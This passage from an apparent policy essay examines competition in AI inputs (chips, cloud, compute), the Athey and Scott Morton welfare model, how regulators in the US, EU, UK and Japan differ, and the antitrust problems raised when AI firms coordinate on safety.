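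Cloud infrastructure is a less clear case, because it is highly concentrated in the United Kingdom but not worldwide. The squares of the three largest providers' worldwide shares (29%, 20% and 13%) add up to 1,410, and the many smaller companies add little. In the United Kingdom, the CMA's ranges for the same three companies give a total between 1,825 and 3,300.

In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) warned the Justice Department that an authority can draw the wrong conclusion about market power if it defines the market wrongly. They are right, but even if the market included every chip that cloud companies design for their own use, and Nvidia's share fell to 50%, the index would still be at least 2,500. The premise holds for accelerators and the memory they need. It is plausible for cloud services in some countries, and weak for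 public web text, which any number of developers can use.

### How long an advantage in computing power lasts

Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) argue that important parts of the AI industry are stable enough to regulate, even though the technology keeps changing. Better algorithms are the main reason to doubt this, because they let a developer get the same result with fewer chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

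In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some of those advanced the frontier.

About 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if they ran at 40% of their rated speed. Renting them at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $174 million. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, training an equally capable model would cost about $29 million after one year and less than $5 million after two. These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, but many start-ups could raise that much.

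Leading developers also benefit from better algorithms, however, and may keep their best methods secret. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer whose methods are six months out of date needs about 2.4 times as much computing power to match a leader. Finding new methods also takes computing power, since researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers also need chips to serve their customers, and the Autorité found that running AI agents costs substantially more than training them.

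Chinese developers are the best test of how much a shortage of chips matters. American export rules have restricted which chips they can buy, yet they produce the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the strongest closed ones. The shortage has delayed them but has not kept them from competing. A company that builds its product on one of these models avoids the cost of training its own. Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) quotes Slater as saying that building on open models in general "removes a significant barrier to entry for startups".

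A delay of some months hardly matters to a company that uses AI to sort invoices, but it matters much more to one that sells the best programming assistant. Some customers also will not use a Chinese model for security reasons. Open models still need chips, so they do little to weaken Nvidia. The advantage from computing power therefore looks lasting at the frontier and in chip supply, but short-lived for products that can use last year's technology. Rules that treated the whole industry as permanently closed to competition would quickly be out of date.

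### Whether market power would harm users

The most developed economic argument for concern comes from a theoretical model in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, by the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton (2025). In the model, a country imports AI from a single foreign supplier. One sector of its economy provides ordinary services without AI. The other consists of many companies with slightly different products, each deciding whether to adopt AI.

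In the paper's main model, a company adopts AI either fully or not at all. A company that adopts it no longer needs any unskilled workers, who have to look for jobs in the other sector, where the extra competition for work lowers their wages. The supplier charges companies two fees, both of which leave the country. The usage fee rises with output and makes products more expensive. The access fee is the same for every company regardless of size, and it reduces the number of companies and therefore the variety of products.

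The model compares national welfare with and without AI by multiplying three ratios:

(*m*₀/*m*₁)^*α* × (*F*/(*F* + *φ*))^(*α*/(*σ* − 1)) × *Y*₁/*Y*₀

*m*₀ and *m*₁ are the costs of producing one unit before and after AI, and *α* is the share of spending that goes to the sector with AI. *F* is a company's other fixed cost, *φ* is the access fee, and *σ* measures how easily customers switch between products. *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are national income before and after AI, relative to prices in the sector without AI. AI benefits the country as a whole if the result is above 1.

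If AI cuts unit costs by 30%, consumers spend half their money in that sector, and *σ* is 3, the first ratio is about 1.195, a gain of nearly 20%. If the access fee equals the other fixed cost, the second ratio is about 0.84. The two multiply to 1.005, so the loss of variety cancels almost the whole gain. If payments abroad and lower wages also reduced national income by 5%, the country would be about 4.5% worse off than without AI.

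Displaced workers can suffer what the paper calls "double harm". Their wages fall when AI arrives, and they pay higher prices when the supplier uses its market power. In the paper's model, every company keeps using AI after a small increase in the supplier's fee, so the increase does not save some jobs as it would in many other models of automation.

Companies could return to the old method, which limits what the supplier can charge. Suppose the old method costs €10 per unit at the new, lower wages, and the AI method needs €3 of skilled labour. Without an access fee, the supplier can charge up to €7 for usage. If a regulator caps the usage fee at €4, the supplier can add an access fee slightly larger than the other fixed cost before any company gives up AI, assuming wages stay the same. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government would have to regulate both fees and should also help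 displaced workers move into productive jobs.

The paper shows how harm could happen but does not measure any. Its assumption that there is a single foreign supplier whose profits all leave the country fits France better than the United States. Even in France, developers compete with one another and with open models, which the paper acknowledges could limit a supplier's power. Companies may also adopt AI gradually and keep some of their workers.

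The effect on workers is disputed. *Price of Intelligence*, an IMF working paper (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025), argues that AI companies with market power already restrict output and charge more, which slows the replacement of workers. The two papers probably disagree because they assume different things about how employers respond to price. But Lehr and Restrepo also find that consumers pay for protecting workers in this way, so both papers support the premise that market power in AI harms its users. The size of the harm depends on how much market power suppliers have.

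### Whether later remedies come too late

Baer and Wheeler, in *Too little, too late*, argue that after-the-fact enforcement is too slow for technology markets. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* makes the same case from experience with Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Officials admitted that their agencies had missed or underestimated the tendency of these markets to end up with one or a few winners. Fines and years-long cases could not restore the lost competition.

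The American cases against Google illustrate the problem with waiting for proof. The Justice Department sued over online search in October 2020. A judge found Google an illegal monopolist in August 2024 and ordered remedies in September 2025, nearly five years after the case began. A second judge found the same about advertising technology. Neither judge broke up the company (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*).

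While the search case was in court, ChatGPT and other chatbots gave people a new way to look things up, and this competition influenced the judge's choice of remedy. Supporters of waiting could say that the market produced a challenger to Google sooner than the court did. Supporters of early action could answer that Google used its search engine and its money to become one of the leaders in AI as well. Both points are true, so the case is poor evidence either that waiting is harmless or that an early break-up would have worked better.

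Enforcement after the fact can take less than five years. The Commission used existing law to order an interim measure on WhatsApp about five months after Meta's new terms shut out rival AI assistants. Understaffing can also cause delay. Umberto Berkani told the French parliamentary inquiry that the Autorité has slightly more than 120 people in its investigation services and four data scientists. According to the Assemblée nationale, he agreed that the large digital companies' resources for litigation are an obstacle. Hiring more investigators and using interim measures more readily would answer part of the case for new rules.

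### The cost of acting too early

Manne and colleagues argue that over-enforcement could cause the harm that authorities want to prevent. If large technology companies expect an investigation whenever they invest in an AI start-up or launch their own AI service, they may do neither, and the market would lose both investment and competition. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, supports their argument, because blocking it as a precaution might have prevented the rise of Google's most important challenger in AI.

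In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy*, Barnett (2026) criticises regulators for investigating a young market with thousands of start-ups before being able to identify any significant harm to competition. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, counts lost investment in advanced AI among the costs of enforcement. The App Association's *Antitrust at a Crossroads* predicts that capital and talent would leave the United States if it copied European rules, but the trade association does not estimate how much would leave.

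Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft plan about $595 billion of capital spending in 2026 while authorities are investigating all three, so scrutiny has not stopped them from investing. But nobody knows what they would have spent without it, or how much more would have gone to Europe. Athey and Scott Morton, who support regulation, also warn that limiting profits too aggressively could weaken the incentive to invest in frontier AI.

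A simple calculation helps show what the two camps disagree about. Let *L* be the loss if a market closes for good, *e* the share of that loss that early action would prevent, and *r* the share that a later remedy would repair. Let *C* be the cost of intervening in a market that would have stayed open anyway. Early action is worthwhile if the probability that the market will close is greater than *C*/(*C* + (*e* − *r*)*L*).

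| | Cheap measure | Cheap measure, good later remedy | Drastic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the market closes (*L*) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share prevented by early action (*e*) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Share repaired later (*r*) | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Cost if unnecessary (*C*) | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Probability needed to justify acting | 20% | 50% | 50% |

The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the cost of intervening when intervention proves necessary. Still, an authority does not need to be sure of harm before it acts if the measure is cheap and a later remedy would work badly. Requiring a cloud provider to let customers take their data elsewhere is fairly cheap, and an authority can withdraw the rule if it proves unnecessary. Breaking up a company is expensive and very hard to reverse. The evidence on AI inputs is good enough to justify market studies, early merger review,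 easier switching and interim orders in urgent cases, but too weak to justify a break-up or general price controls.

### Different choices in Washington, Brussels, London and Tokyo

The authorities differ partly because their laws have different aims. According to *Antitrust Undone* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF, EU competition law tends to protect markets with many independent companies competing fairly, while American law has focused on efficiency and consumer welfare since the late 1970s. ITIF prefers the American approach and objects to campaigns that target companies for being large.

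| | Ex ante rules | Ex post enforcement | Recent action on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general law for large platforms | Agencies investigate and sue | Inquiries into Nvidia and, reportedly, Arm |
| European Union | Digital Markets Act | Commission and national authorities bring abuse cases | WhatsApp order; provisional findings against two cloud services |
| United Kingdom | Rules of conduct for companies with strategic market status | CMA brings abuse cases | Publishers' right to withhold content from Google's AI |
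| Japan | Smartphone law covering operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines | Japan Fair Trade Commission applies the general monopoly law | Studies of generative AI markets |

The United States relies most heavily on enforcement after the fact. Its agencies may investigate early, but they usually have to persuade a judge before they can force a company to change. The EU has gone furthest with rules set in advance, but its Digital Markets Act does not directly cover chips or electricity, so Nvidia's conduct in Europe is still handled through ordinary abuse-of-dominance cases.

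Britain chose an approach in between. The CMA writes its rules for one company at a time, so it can tailor them more closely than the EU's lawmakers could. It has also come under pressure to intervene less, and in 2025 the British government told it to prioritise growth and investment. Japan's smartphone law, which has applied in full since December 2025, is narrower and covers AI mainly where an assistant depends on a phone or search engine. For chips and cloud services, Japan has mostly studied the market.

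Unusually, France's authority supports EU rules for the cloud but wants to use existing law first for AI agents. Berkani argued for caution at the Assemblée nationale because a rule that applies automatically has to make economic sense in every situation it covers, whereas a case lets the authority look at the facts. He said the Digital Markets Act met this standard because its rules cover practices that authorities already knew from earlier cases. Lawmakers have few such cases to draw on for AI inputs.

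### Dependence on foreign suppliers

A country can have strong competition and still depend on foreign suppliers. If three American cloud providers competed fiercely for every French customer, authorities would have no grounds to object under competition law, even if no French provider existed. A merger between the only two French providers might make France less dependent, but it would leave customers who wanted a French provider with only one option.

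In his Bonn speech, Cœuré left trade-offs over aims such as economic sovereignty to elected politicians. He was speaking about mergers in general and did not mention AI. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, he expects the European Commission's new merger guidelines to be an important reference on how much weight to give such aims.

Cœuré had been more specific a year earlier, when he told French senators that the best way to support Europe's competitiveness and sovereignty was to make it easier for merging companies to prove the benefits of their deals (Comte, 2025, *Easier efficiency claims will reinforce EU competition policy, Coeuré says*). He opposed relaxing merger control or judging every deal on a world scale, because many markets are still national. A merger between two French companies might look harmless on a world scale but leave French customers with one supplier.

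Berkani told the parliamentary inquiry that competition law is strictly neutral about nationality, so an abuse is equally unlawful whether the company is European, American or Chinese. He added that the Autorité would be glad to see European digital companies grow dominant enough for it to penalise them, because that would mean such companies existed.

Even in the United States, which has most of the leading companies, Slater rejected protecting them to strengthen the country. PYMNTS's *Slater Warns Monopolies Endanger US Security* (2025) reports her argument that American security and technological leadership depend on open competition, and that the country does not need "national champions" to keep up with China.

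There are serious economic reasons to worry about dependence, though. Athey and Scott Morton point out that a country that lets its own industry disappear may find it very costly to rebuild, and will have less power to bargain over import prices. A hostile government might also gain control of the supplier and use it for purposes other than profit. The American order that suspended two Anthropic models shortly before the Évian summit showed that a government can cut off supply without a commercial motive.

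These are good reasons for a government to pay for domestic capacity or keep a second supplier, but poor reasons for a competition authority to decide a case differently. An authority has no special knowledge of foreign policy and no mandate from voters. Companies could not predict its decisions if the owner's nationality mattered. A rule against foreign suppliers could also lead other countries to treat French companies the same way.

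The Autorité can still help when parliament has chosen the aim. Berkani recalled a bill from about thirteen years ago to create a unified French railway group. The Autorité accepted the bill's clear industrial purpose, assessed whether each measure was proportionate to it and identified those that might restrict competition too much. It could do the same with a plan to favour European cloud providers in public contracts. Berkani warned that such preferences have limits, because small French companies may be unable to handle the contracts and large foreign ones may not bother to meet purely French conditions.

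Some measures serve both aims. Making it easier for customers to move their data and software strengthens their bargaining position and lets them leave their provider if a foreign government interferes. An authority can support such measures on competition grounds alone.

### Competition and cooperation on AI safety

In September 2026 competition law became an issue in the debate over AI safety, from which it had mostly been absent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had by then been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

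The EU's antitrust chief said that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. This is plausible in some respects. Customers with a choice can leave a supplier with a poor safety record, and a fault in one company's model does less damage if other customers use different models. A regulator can also compare several companies' precautions.

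But competition can also discourage caution. Suppose that three more months of testing would cost each of two developers €10 million and save each €15 million in expected losses from accidents. Each would gain €5 million if both tested. Suppose also that a developer that tests alone loses €30 million of business to its rival. It would then be €25 million worse off, so neither will go first. Developers have even less reason to test if most of the damage from an accident would fall on other people.

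The two companies could solve this by agreeing to delay their products, but a cartel might want the same agreement. Customers would wait longer for better models, and the companies could keep charging for the old ones. Sharing information about a dangerous fault, or a method for finding one, restricts competition much less than agreeing on release dates or limits on training.

AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could coordinate a slowdown, which is the riskier kind of agreement, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the established companies want to keep newcomers out. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time,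 according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown would most suit the companies already in front. But a measure that benefits them can also prevent accidents, so their motives do not settle whether it is a good idea. A senior American official was more open to persuasion and, according to Law360, thought enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

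Existing law allows more cooperation between competitors than the request for an exemption might suggest. In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on new guidance about such collaboration. In its reply, the Mercatus Center argued that cooperation in AI can promote competition, because fixed costs are high and companies often have technologies that work better together. EU law can exempt an agreement between competitors if its benefits outweigh the restriction of competition and consumers get a fair share of those benefits. Companies that wanted to share safety tests could probably meet these conditions, especially if they published the results and let smaller developers take part.

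A joint limit on training would be much harder to justify, because it would certainly harm customers and nobody can measure its benefit well. If such a limit is necessary, a government can impose it on every developer by law. Each company would then know that its rivals had to wait too, and none would need an agreement with a competitor. Lawmakers would have to decide how long the wait should be, and would probably need the companies' own technical evidence to do so.
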